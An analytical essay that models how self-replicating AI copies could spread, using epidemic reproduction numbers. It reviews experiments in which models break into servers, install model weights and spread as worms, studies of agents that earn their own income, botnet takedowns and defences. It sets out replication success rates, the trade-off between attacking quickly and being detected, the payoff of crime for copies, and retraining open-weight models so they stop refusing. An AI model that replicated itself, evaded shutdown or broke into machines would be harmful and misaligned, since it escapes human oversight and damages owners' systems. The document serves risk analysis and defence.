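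By 23 October, iLands was advertising several successes on its home page, including a $105 contract to make a business easier to find online, $100 for the rights to two songs, and $25 for a history of a railway tunnel. The five sales with a stated price total $275. The site counted 77,508 active agents that day. If each still spent an average of 23 cents a day, their computing cost about $18,000 a day in total. The page lists only a selection of successes, so total income was presumably higher than $275, but the company describes the $25 history as the first fully completed case in its programme for outside earnings.

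At the time of Tang's statement, 173 agents were in Deep Rest, well under one per cent. The others were not necessarily paying for their own computing, because new agents were still using up their starting credits and Tang wrote that the company was covering much of the cost itself.

The number of agents nearly tripled between that statement and late October, but people created them and the company subsidised them, so this growth is not evidence about R either.

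Curiosity also explains some of the income. Bronsdon wrote to an iLands agent after seeing a philosopher's post about it that had more than a million views. The first agents to ask strangers for work benefit from novelty, but that benefit shrinks as more agents do the same. Jeff Sebo, who studies the ethics of AI at New York University, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week.

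Agents can also work for one another. ASPERN's *Where agents are being paid*, a website that tracks such payments, counts 411,027 jobs between agents on one network and about $1.0 million settled between agents altogether. If the total covers only those jobs, the average payment was about $2.40. This trade can enrich particular agents, but it only moves money between them, so a whole population of copies has to get its money from outside.

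### A fleet that can buy its own servers

The iLands agents can write emails and songs, but people have to create each agent. Dogariu and Pouwelse's servers can't write, but after a person sets up the first one, each server creates its own successor. It rents a new server from a hosting marketplace, pays in Bitcoin, installs the software, creates a wallet for the new server and transfers 40 per cent of its remaining Bitcoin to it. A server that is about to expire sends its remaining Bitcoin to the richest server it can find.

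The program follows fixed rules and uses no AI. Buying and setting up a server, the step that K and p describe, evidently needs no intelligence when the seller offers a suitable interface. The developers also kept some control over the fleet. Each server checks for new code every minute and installs whatever they have published, so one update could have stopped them all.

The fleet earned no real money, because Dogariu and Pouwelse ran it on a private copy of the Bitcoin network and an imitation of the hosting marketplace. They set the simulated income at ten times the rent because roughly half of the payments failed to arrive. The servers still received several times what they cost.

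A server costs €3.27 a day and holds 400 gigabytes, so it would have to earn about €245 a month per terabyte to break even. Real customers would be unlikely to pay that much, because commercial storage costs €20 to €25. At that price, a server would earn about a tenth of its rent. Dogariu and Pouwelse suggest that the fleet could instead serve people who would pay more because other companies might take down their files. They leave open how to get those people to pay.

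### Whether competition removes the profit

Even if agents become much better at paid work, copies may not profit from it. As long as the price leaves a profit, anyone can rent the same chips, run the same model and charge slightly less. The price then falls towards the costs of the cheapest seller, which is unlikely to be a copy working on its own. A person who directs an agent has a bank account and a verified identity, and does not have to keep replacing agents that hosting companies shut down. To keep R at one in the example, copies would have to charge at least 17 per cent more than their work costs them.

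Payment companies are adding to the advantage of agents with owners. *Visa Launches an Agent Wallet That Lets AI Agents Earn Stablecoins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Visa launched an experimental wallet for people in the US who want an agent to earn money from creative tasks. The owner verifies the agent with a Visa card, so a copy without a cardholder could not register. Businesses can then check that a request comes from a registered agent.

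Copies would also compete with one another. Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to push down freelancers' wages, because the agents can work continuously and replicate cheaply. That would lower the copies' own income too. In a small example of such competition, dozens of agents emailed Sebo, apparently independently, since Tang found no sign that anyone had coordinated them. If copies of one model tend to have the same ideas about whom to approach and what to sell, w will fall as their number grows.

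There may be too few buyers at any price. *The Economy Has Spoken* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, filled up with AI-made goods that nobody was buying.

Qu and colleagues reply to doubts about self-sufficiency that an agent needs only one narrow kind of profitable work, not profits everywhere or all the time, and that falling costs will make more kinds profitable. But cheaper computing may not help copies at all if competition lowers prices along with costs, because halving w, c and K in the formula leaves R unchanged.

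The point about narrow fields is more convincing, because competition removes profits only where competitors turn up, and that can take a while. At $36 a day, a copy in the example earns the cost of one working successor in about ten days. If nobody else noticed the opportunity for a few months, the population could grow considerably before the price fell. Some work might also stay unserved for longer because respectable companies refuse it, as with the files that Dogariu and Pouwelse have in mind.

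Crime is the most worrying case. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that adjusts its behaviour to increase its income may find that illegal work pays better, even if nobody designed it to break the law. They think training a model to respect the law would make this less likely but could not rule it out. A copy doing such work would compete with criminals rather than with law-abiding people and companies. Criminals can use the same models, but they usually want to be paid for the risk of going to prison. A copy cannot go to prison, so it could charge the same price and spend the extra money on new copies.

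Illegal work would probably also get copies shut down sooner, and R depends on the daily surplus multiplied by the lifetime. Suppose it paid $60 a day but reduced the average lifetime from 30 days to ten. Compared with work paying $36 a day, the surplus would triple and the lifetime would fall to a third, so R would still be 2.88. But the population would grow three times as fast, doubling in less than four days instead of eleven if the rates of copying and removal were constant.

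## Copies that run on computing power they have taken

A copy that breaks into other people's computers needs no income to cover running costs or a set-up fee, because the owners pay for the hardware and electricity. The number of successors it leaves depends on how many machines it can take over before someone stops it. This makes it the most like an epidemic of all the ways AI copies could multiply. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, have spread like this for decades.

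### Contacts, success and survival

The spread of a disease depends on how many people a patient meets each day, the chance of infecting each of them, and how many days the patient stays infectious. The equivalent for AI copies is

R = m × p × L

where m is the number of machines a copy tries to take over per day, p is the chance that an attempt ends with a working copy on the machine, and L is, as before, the average number of days a copy lasts. A copy that tries two machines a day, succeeds with one in twenty and lasts twelve days has an R of 2 × 0.05 × 12 = 1.2. If owners found and deleted the copies after eight days, R would be 0.8.

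Even if an agent fails nineteen times out of twenty, its copies would spread in the first of these cases. A failed attempt only takes up a copy's time, unless it attracts attention.

The three factors affect one another. The copy in the example could try twenty machines a day instead of two, but if the extra traffic got it caught after one day, R would fall from 1.2 to 1.0. A slower, more careful copy might succeed more often and last longer, but it would try fewer machines.

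The value of p also depends on whether the machine has a weakness, whether the copy can find it and get in, and whether the machine can run whatever the copy installs. The last condition matters a great deal for a language model but hardly at all for an ordinary worm, which is small enough to run on almost anything.

### Uneven networks

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, two researchers at IBM, applied epidemic theory to computer viruses in 1991. In their model, each machine is linked to certain others, for example because their users exchange software. An infected machine passes the virus along each link at a rate β and is cleaned at a rate d. If every machine has about k links, R is kβ/d, and the virus can cause an epidemic only if R is greater than one. Kephart and White concluded that imperfect defences can work very well. Not every machine needs protection, as long as people clean infected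 ones fast enough to keep R below one.

In 2001, the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed that this reassuring result depends on machines having similar numbers of links. In many real networks, most machines have a few links and a handful have a huge number. A machine with many links is more likely to catch a virus and also passes it to more machines, so the number of links counts twice:

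R = (β/d) × (average of k²) / (average of k)

If every machine has 10 links, the fraction on the right is 10. Suppose instead that 99 machines in 100 have 5 links each and the remaining one has 505. The average is still 10, but the fraction is now about 258. If β/d is 0.01, R is 0.1 in the even network and 2.6 in the uneven one.

Larger networks tend to have larger hubs, and in the networks that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied, the fraction grows without limit as the network grows. The threshold is still at R = 1, but the value of β/d needed to reach it approaches zero, so even a virus that spreads very poorly can persist. They suggested that this could explain why some virus strains had survived for many months even though antivirus software against them was available within days or weeks. Real networks are finite, so the value of β/d they require is never exactly zero.

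It is unclear how far this applies to AI copies. A copy that can contact any address on the internet does not depend on a fixed set of links. But other kinds of hub exist, such as an administrator's account that gives access to every machine in a company.

### Machines that run the model and machines that only extend its reach

Most computers can't run a capable language model, but *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that can use them anyway. When it takes over a machine with a powerful enough graphics processor, it installs the model there. On any other machine it installs only the scaffolding, which sends queries to a model on one of the better-equipped machines. A machine with only the scaffolding may be able to reach parts of the network that the others can't. It still counts as running a copy, because the agent on it picks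 its own targets and starts new copies.

A single average is not enough to describe a population with two kinds of host. Epidemiologists use a next-generation matrix, which lists how many new infections of each kind one infection of each kind causes. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Where the copy runs | New machines that can run the model | New machines that only extend its reach |
|---|---|---|
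| On a machine that can run the model | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| On a machine that only extends its reach | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If the worm could infect only machines that can run the model, a hundred copies would take over 60 more, those would take over 36, and the population would die out. If it could infect only weaker machines, a hundred copies would take over 50, and those would have no model to consult anyway. When both kinds are available, a hundred copies take over 60 machines that can run the model and 50 that can't. Those 110 copies then take over 66 and 55, for a total of 121. The population grows by 10% in each generation, so R is 1.1, although neither kind of machine could sustain it alone.

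The answer is easy to see here because the two rows are the same. In general, R is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which the population grows per generation once the mixture of hosts has settled down. If the rows are (A, B) and (C, D), then

R = ½ [A + D + √((A − D)² + 4BC)]

Suppose a copy on a machine that can run the model takes over, on average, 0.6 machines of the same kind and 2 weaker ones, while a copy on a weaker machine takes over only 0.1 and 0.5. The formula gives an R of exactly 1, because most successors are on weaker machines and take over few machines themselves. A population of 20 copies on stronger machines and 80 on weaker ones would just replace itself. Observing only the copies on stronger machines would give a count of 2.6 successors each and wrongly suggest rapid growth.

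The matrix also shows that defenders can stop a worm without protecting the machines it needs most. If they secured all the weaker machines in the table, R would fall from 1.1 to 0.6, even if every machine with a powerful processor stayed exposed.

Copies on weaker machines stop working if they lose contact with every model, which the matrix leaves out. When a machine hosting a model fails, the worm that Guan and colleagues built redirects the copies' queries to another, so losing one host does little damage while there are several.

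### A worm in a simulated company

Guan and colleagues tested their worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, designed to resemble a company's network. The machines included Linux and Windows computers and simulated smart devices. The researchers gave every machine at least one weakness of a kind common in real companies, and none ran antivirus or monitoring software. Each machine could contact all the others. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

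In each of 15 runs, the worm started as one copy with no information about the network and ran for seven days without human help. On average, it correctly identified the weakness of 31.3 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and started copies on 20.4. The longest line of descent had 5.1 generations on average and seven at most.

Individual attempts gained full control of the machine 44 per cent of the time, and two thirds of the failures came from faulty code rather than a wrong diagnosis. Once the worm controlled a machine, it started a copy there in 88 per cent of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives a success rate of about 39 per cent for a complete attempt, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) gives a similar figure of about 37 per cent. The worm still reached 62 per cent of the machines because different copies kept retrying those where earlier attempts had failed.

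The 88 per cent depended a lot on help from the researchers. The model made constant mistakes when installing its own software, so they wrote tools that did most of the installation and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. This help is fair in a test of what a skilled person could release, but less so in a test of what a model could do after escaping by itself.

The worm took about five days to reach half of the machines. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the hundreds of model calls each target required. A conventional worm repeats one prepared attack and can spread much faster, but it fails on machines with the right patch. The new worm works out a different attack for each machine, so one patch lowers its p only a little. The researchers also tested it on three machines with weaknesses that became public after the model's training ended. When it could consult published information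 about those weaknesses, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

The number of copies grew linearly at first and then more slowly. Growth would have accelerated if every copy had kept taking over machines at the same rate. A likely reason it didn't is that the worm took the easiest machines first, leaving harder targets for each new copy. The network also had only 33 machines, which left little room for acceleration.

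Guan and colleagues had only 30 graphics processors for all their simulated networks, so a shared pool ran the model for every copy, and no copy depended on stolen computing power. Five of the 33 machines represented computers with their own graphics processors, but when the worm took one over, it started a copy there without installing the model. The researchers tested installation separately, on machines with real graphics processors, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 per cent). They describe the worm as self-sustaining, but this conclusion combines the results of two experiments. They acknowledge that a worm with only one machine running its model might spread more slowly.

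We can roughly estimate what the combined process would have achieved. If the five better-equipped machines were as easy to take over as the rest, the worm would have controlled three or four of them by the end of the week. At a success rate of 68.8 per cent, two or three would then have been running the model. Those machines could probably have kept the other copies going, though more slowly than the shared pool did.

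### Taking the model along

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an agent could both break into a server and get a complete model working on it, which could mean moving about 119 gigabytes of weights. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed the largest of the Qwen models instead.

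| Model | Installed | Runs | Success in all runs | Success when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 26 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 124 | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 59 | 27% | 33% |
| Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 14% | 16% |
| Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 72% | 81% |
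| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 15% | 33% |

The 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 is the most impressive figure in the table, but it is not a rate of self-replication, because Opus 4.6 left a Qwen model on the server instead of a copy of itself. That model succeeded in 19 per cent of its own attempts. If such a chain continued, its R would soon be that of the Qwen model, however capable the first attacker had been.

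Air and colleagues emphasise the last column, which leaves out refusals. That makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but R has to include refusals, because a copy that refuses to attack leaves no successors. When Qwen3.5-122B had to break into the third server in a row, it refused in 327 of 421 runs and succeeded in six, which is 6 per cent of the runs in which it cooperated but little more than 1 per cent of all runs. However, Air and colleagues point out that anyone who wanted to release such a copy could first retrain an open-weight model not to refuse.

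For most of these models, breaking into a server was easier than getting a working model running on it. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the first server in 64 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse. It then handed the installation to a second agent, which found the model's files in only 26 per cent. Opus 4 gained control every time but got a working model running on the server in only two of 36 runs.

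A success rate of 19 per cent may be more than enough for replication to sustain itself, because a successful replication took only 30 to 60 minutes. A copy that tried one suitable server per hour would take over one about every five hours. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed its chain of three servers, on different continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that few internet-connected servers have the processors that such a copy needs. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that are powerful enough, reachable and vulnerable. In their tests, the instructions named the target, so the AI did not have to find one.

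### Cheap devices

Millions of household devices are much easier to find and often badly protected. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman write that small models may be months away from replicating on devices such as smart ovens and unbranded television boxes. They expect a population of these copies to double in days and to be hard to shut down because it has no central point.

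*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports a first test of whether Android television boxes could run a useful model at all. The test used 15 boxes, bought for about $55 each, and divided a model of 26 billion weights among them because none had enough memory for the whole model. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about 34,000 a day. If breaking into a machine took 300 calls to the model and each answer were 300 tokens long, a single attempt would take the boxes almost three days.

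A copy spread over 15 boxes also has to take over 15 more to produce one successor, so the contact formula becomes

R = m × p × L / 15

Even if every attempt succeeded, a copy that needed three days per box and lasted a month would take over only ten or eleven boxes, giving an R of about 0.7. It could take over many more if, after its first success, it wrote a small program to use on every box of the same type. But then it would spread much as ordinary malware does, and the model would be useful mainly when the program reached an unfamiliar device.

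*Claude团队又搞事*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes the researchers' estimate of the possible scale. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under remote control), infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly television boxes and cheap routers. If each copy ran on a group of 15 devices, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies. Together, the copies would produce only as much output as about 40 H100s, perhaps a few racks of the data-centre chips on which Air and colleagues ran their largest model.

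The second question was whether a model could install another model on unfamiliar hardware, and a model with 9 billion weights did so on eight of nine types. The third test combined the steps. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and planted an AI worm on one. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and, according to 量子位, seven in the fifth. The smaller open-weight models completed individual steps but never the whole sequence, though Zhou and Freeman expected models of that size to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

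GLM-5.2 is much too large to run on such devices, so it was installing a model with 8 billion weights instead of copying itself. The installed models would count towards R only if they could help add more, and there was no evidence that any model small enough for these devices could do GLM-5.2's job. Each new device could still extend GLM-5.2's reach, but only while GLM-5.2 kept running on a bigger machine elsewhere.

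Saxton's own experiment illustrates how unreliable the smallest models are. Saxton installed a model with a billion weights on a cheap household computer and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control. The model then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

### Objections to the experiments

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, dismissed the Anthropic study the day after it appeared. Nolan quotes three of his objections: the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and had still failed to demonstrate what its headline suggested.

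The objection about passwords is the most serious, because it concerns p directly. If every device in the test is unprotected, the test measures how well the worm installs a model, but not how often it would get into a device in someone's home. Zhou and Freeman accept this. According to Saxton, they call the results an upper bound for this reason and say "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". However, Kimwolf's two million devices show that a great many devices are unprotected, or nearly so, and that getting into them does not take a language model.

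The worm's instructions to spread matter less, because a criminal who released one would give it the same instructions, and R measures what copies do, whatever their reason. The instructions do count against using the study as evidence for a different claim, that a model would start replicating of its own accord. Software launched the programs, and a copy in the outside world would have to bring such software with it or do without. Air and colleagues had one version of their agent start the next attack itself, instead of having their software start it. With Qwen3.5-122B, this produced a working replica in two of 32 runs.

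Other critics doubt that AI adds much to what criminals can already do. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. The specialists cited in Begeek's *Des IA autonomes pourraient bientôt créer leurs propres botnets* (2026) find the threat credible but similar to existing botnets. They think AI mainly makes cybercriminals' work easier and that the usual security measures remain the best protection. A month before the Anthropic study, Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that experts doubted a botnet of AI agents could take over the internet.

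The contact formula partly supports these critics. An ordinary botnet program uses almost no memory, runs on a single device and can try to infect thousands of others per day. An AI copy of the kind Zhou and Freeman describe needs fifteen devices and might try to infect one more every few days. It would also have to compete for those devices with the botnets that already occupy them. Its advantage is a higher p against machines that a fixed program can't infect, which matters most where ordinary malware has run out of easy targets.

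Experts who discussed the Palisade study in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought it was too soon to panic. For one of them, Casanova-Mazet, the new part was how fast the success rates had risen within a year. That rise is a reason to repeat the measurements often, but the rates are still for easy targets.

### Why the results do not give R for the internet

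All three groups measured part of p under conditions that made success likely, but none measured m or L for machines that nobody had prepared. Guan and colleagues' worm faced no defenders, and the experiment stopped after a week. Air and colleagues shut down their chain after the third server, and the Anthropic trials ended once the worm had reached the available devices. The researchers therefore determined how long copies lasted in these experiments.

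R could be almost anything, depending on the missing factors. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 per cent of the attempts that it did not refuse. Suppose a copy spends an hour on each attempt and lasts ten days, which Air and colleagues cite as the median time that companies take to detect an intruder. If it never ran short of suitable targets, R would be 24 × 0.33 × 10, or about 80. If only one machine in a thousand were both vulnerable and powerful enough, and the copy had to spend an hour on each to find out, R would be about 0.08. Both values are compatible with everything that Air and colleagues measured. In practice the copy could probably rule out most machines within seconds, but scanning so many might get it caught long before the ten days were over.

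A worm can also take over many machines inside one company without being able to spread to others. Similarly, an infection can pass to almost everyone in a household without spreading through the town, so epidemiologists count how many other households each infected household infects. Guan and colleagues' worm reached about 20 machines per network. If one in forty of those machines led to a break-in at another company, each infected company would infect 0.5 others on average, and the outbreak would end after a few companies, even though the worm had taken over most of the machines in each. If one in ten did, each company would infect two others on average. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, because the simulation included no other companies.

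## What removes copies and what limits their number

Defenders can end a population of AI copies without making the copies any worse at spreading, if they stop them soon enough. The experiments with AI worms did not establish how long it would take to stop the copies, but real computer owners, hosting companies and police have fought ordinary malware for decades, and researchers have measured how fast it disappeared.

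### How copies end

A copy may stop for any of these reasons:

- a hosting company or the machine's owner shuts it down;
- a company closes an account or cancels an access key that the copy depends on;
- the copy runs out of money, or someone takes it;
- the hardware fails, or its owner restarts or replaces it;
- someone cleans the machine and fixes the weakness through which the copy got in.

Each cause of removal has its own chance per day, and the removal rate is roughly their sum. Suppose that each day hosts shut down 5 per cent of copies, another 1.7 per cent run out of money and 0.3 per cent are lost to hardware failures. The removal rate is then 7 per cent a day, so a copy lasts about 14 days on average. If hosts shut down copies at twice the rate, the average would fall to about eight days. To cut it to seven days, half the original figure, hosts would have to shut down copies at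 2.4 times the rate, because they don't affect the other causes.

Installing a patch does not always remove a copy. WannaCry was a worm that encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in 2017 and demanded a ransom. Mackenzie notes in *WannaCry Aftershock* that machines infected before their owners installed the patch kept attacking others afterwards. Patching lowers p, the chance that future attempts succeed, but someone still has to clean the machine to shorten L, the copy's lifetime.

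Halving the lifetime of copies halves R if they start new ones at a steady rate. A copy that starts one successor every ten days has an R of 3 if it lasts 30 days and 1.5 if it lasts 15. The effect is greater for copies that have to save money before starting each successor. The copy that earned $36 a day in the earlier example has an R of about 2.5 if it loses its savings when it is shut down. Halving its lifetime reduces R to about 1.1, because many copies stop before they can afford their first successor.

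If copies reproduce early, a shorter lifetime may make no difference. All the births in Dogariu and Pouwelse's fleet without income came in the first 25 days, so shutting down every server at the age of 25 days would not have prevented any of them.

### How much reproduction defenders have to prevent

If defenders prevent a share f of new copies, R falls to (1 − f)R. That is below one if

f > 1 − 1/R

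| R without the defence | Share of new copies to prevent | Equivalent lifetime, if copies used to last 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5% | 28.6 days |
| 1.5 | 33% | 20 days |
| 2 | 50% | 15 days |
| 5 | 80% | 6 days |
| 10 | 90% | 3 days |

These are the values at which R equals one, so defenders have to do slightly better. Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how many people to vaccinate. Several mediocre defences can together be enough. If identity checks prevent half of all new copies and faster shutdowns prevent half of the rest, only a quarter remain, which brings R below one if it was below 4 to begin with.

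The formula assumes that defenders prevent new copies at random, but if a few machines account for most of the spread, defenders can do much better by protecting those machines. In the earlier network, where one machine in 100 had 505 links, R was 2.6. Defenders who protected machines at random would have to cover 61 per cent of them to bring R down to one. If they protected only the 1 per cent with the most links, R would fall to about 0.05.

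### How fast people patch and clean machines

In July 2001, the worm Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Researchers probed 10,000 of those machines every day to see whether their owners had installed the patch. In the last week of July, despite heavy news coverage, the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5 per cent a day. The share of machines that were patched rose from 32 to 64 per cent only after the worm began to spread again on 1 August. By mid-August, that share was 66 per cent in Britain but 13 per cent in China. A population of copies can survive in the places where people are slowest to act, even if R is below one everywhere else.

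*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) assumes that a vulnerable machine has a 1 in 144 chance of being patched on any given day. At that rate, about 7 per cent of these machines would be patched after ten days and half after about 100 days. Guan and colleagues warn that an AI worm could start using a newly published weakness within days, before most organisations can patch it.

More recent figures are no better. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites Verizon data showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of the weaknesses that attackers were known to be using, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Security teams dealt with each case they got to about as quickly as before, but the number of cases had grown by 78 per cent.

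Worms that spread across the whole internet were common until the 2010s. In *AI Replication*, the security researcher Rohlf (2024) attributes their decline partly to faster patching, better detection, organised efforts to neutralise worms as they spread, and a greater variety of software. All of these would also reduce the R of AI copies. But patching has recently slowed, and software variety is less of an obstacle to a worm that works out a new attack for each machine.

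Removing copies can take years even when nobody is defending them, as the Conficker worm shows. It appeared in November 2008, just after Microsoft had released a patch for the weakness it used. Two months later, a third of all machines still lacked the patch. Defenders seized most of the web addresses from which infected machines received commands, and the worm's owners eventually abandoned it, but its copies kept spreading. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found that the number of infected machines peaked around the end of 2010, probably because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. The number then fell by 37 per cent a year in the median country, and nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

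A decline of 37 per cent a year is about 0.13 per cent a day. If there were no new infections during the decline, infections must have lasted about two years on average. If infections lasted ten days, R must have been about 0.987, with new infections replacing almost all of the ones people removed. The decline alone fits either explanation, though Asghari and colleagues mention that some companies had serious trouble with reinfection.

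Several countries had set up national centres to tell people about infected machines and help clean them. Asghari and colleagues compared these countries with others and found no visible effect on how fast Conficker infections declined. One possible reason is that internet providers ignored Conficker because it no longer did anything for its owners.

### What happens after a takedown

Emotet was a botnet that criminals used to install other malware. In January 2021, police from several countries seized its servers and used them to send infected machines a file that would remove it in April. Even after this thorough takedown, Emotet returned in November, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing it. In the terms used for AI copies, the police ended the existing chains of replication but could not prevent a new one from starting.

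Mirai returned in a different way, through copycats. It controlled 200,000 to 300,000 devices such as cameras and routers at its peak, and many other botnets copied it after its creators published its code, as *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) describes. The creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but that did not stop the copycats. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) reports that one descendant was still active two years after a court-authorised operation against it. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) reports a new one in August 2026. Open-weight models pose the same problem, because anyone who has the files can start a new copy after defenders have shut down every running one.

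Copies of WannaCry checked a certain web address before attacking and stopped if they got an answer, so two researchers ended the outbreak on its first day by registering the address. But other people altered the program to skip the check, and Mackenzie found these versions still spreading two years later. *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* (Kopriva, 2022) reported that in July 2022, more than five years after the outbreak, 5,565 machines on the open internet appeared to have the weakness WannaCry had used, although some were probably decoys.

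For copies that depend on income, a better comparison is the market for services that knock websites offline for a fee. In December 2022, the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 such services, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent, but for at most about six weeks. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites a finding that most earlier takedowns also had little effect after six weeks.

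However, the sites that came back had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. A person running such a service can wait for customers to return, but an AI copy that lost most of its income would soon be unable to pay the rent on its servers. Defenders might do more damage by separating copies from their customers than by shutting down servers that copies can replace within a day. Closing payment accounts would do less damage, because AI copies would probably use cryptocurrency from the beginning. When PayPal closed the accounts of these services in 2017, their revenue dropped sharply, but they switched to cryptocurrency.

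The operation also frightened some operators into quitting. Such deterrence would not work on AI copies. As Rohlf puts it, "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." It could still deter people from releasing the copies.

A raid that leaves R unchanged and above one delays growth, unless the survivors die out by chance. Suppose police remove 90 per cent of the copies in a population with an R of 1.5 and an average lifetime of ten days. If nothing else limits their growth, the survivors return to the old number in about six and a half weeks. With an R of 1.05 they would need 15 months, and they might well die out first. Ten surviving copies have a 61 per cent chance of dying out if R is 1.05, but only one chance in a thousand if R is 2.

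Data on the botnet Mozi come close to measuring R in the wild. Mozi runs on routers, video recorders and similar devices, and each infected device passes the program on, so there is no central server to seize. In late 2023 either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that shut the program down. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found about 12,500 infected devices a day nearly two years later. Studies from before the takedown had found between 10,000 and 20,000 a day.

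Half of Mozi infections ended within about ten hours, and the average lasted two days. Since the total stayed roughly level for months, each infection must have led to about one more, which means several thousand new infections every day. Nobody seemed to be running Mozi, as the researchers saw no new versions and the newest vulnerability it used dated from 2022. A population's effective R can evidently stay at one for years without any intelligence, as long as people keep leaving devices unprotected.

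Sality, another botnet without a central server, ran for 23 years before an international operation brought it down in September 2026 (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*). The operation only cut the infected machines off from new malicious programs. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* describes cleaning up those machines as a longer task that was just beginning.

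### The ceiling

Copies also limit one another, because they use up the things they need. Take all the machines that a copy could run on as its niche, and suppose that copies already occupy a share x of them. If a copy picks its targets at random, a share x of its attempts are wasted on occupied machines, so

effective R = R(1 − x)

where R on the right is the basic reproduction number, the value in an empty niche. The population settles where the effective R is one:

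x = 1 − 1/R

The population levels off at 5 per cent of its niche if the basic R is 1.05, at a third if it is 1.5 and at half if it is 2. Defenders have to prevent the same share of new copies to stop the population growing, because an occupied machine is as useless to a new copy as a protected one.

Kimwolf's two million household devices, in groups of 15, would have room for about 133,000 copies. If these devices were the whole niche, the population would level off at about 6,300 copies with an R of 1.05, 12,100 with an R of 1.1, and 67,000 with an R of 2. A population that has only just become self-sustaining is therefore small compared with its niche, but its size is very sensitive to further changes in R.

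Protecting machines lowers the limit on the number of copies well before it eliminates them. If defenders secure a share f of the niche, copies occupy 1 − f − 1/R of it. With an R of 2, protecting a quarter of the machines would halve the population, and protecting half would eliminate it.

All this assumes that a machine becomes available again once its copy has gone, as Mozi's devices seem to. If every owner instead patched the machine for good, the copies would deplete the niche and die out. In the standard epidemic model, they would occupy a total of 9 per cent of the niche before dying out if R was 1.05, and 58 per cent if R was 1.5. Conficker fell between full reuse and permanent patching. It filled its niche, then shrank for years as people cleaned or replaced old computers.

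The number of vulnerable devices can also grow. At one internet provider in Pakistan, the number of devices attacking others with Mozi rose from 4 to 1,014 after early September 2025, although Mozi itself had not changed. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that someone had connected many old, vulnerable devices.

Copies that earn enough to cover their costs compete for customers and for hardware to rent. In the earlier example, a copy had to earn $28.17 a day for R to reach one. If customers spent a million dollars a day on work that copies could do, and the copies split that money equally, their number would stop growing at about 35,500. It would stop at a lower number if their demand for hardware pushed up rents. The carrying capacity is set by whichever runs short first, customer spending or hardware.

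### METR's estimates

METR's 2024 paper *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* examined how much money and hardware a population of rogue agents could obtain, and found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication.

As a source of income, METR considered business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to get a company to send them money. Agents that captured 5 per cent of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Renting an H200 chip costs $50 to $100 a day, so $200 million would rent 5,500 to 11,000 of them for a year.

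The 5 per cent is an assumption, and no agent is known to have earned close to that sum. But criminals do make this much. Rohlf cites estimates that North Korea stole between $600 million and $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022, and that the average ransom paid after a cyberattack in 2024 was about $5 million. It is uncertain whether copies could take this money from existing fraudsters.

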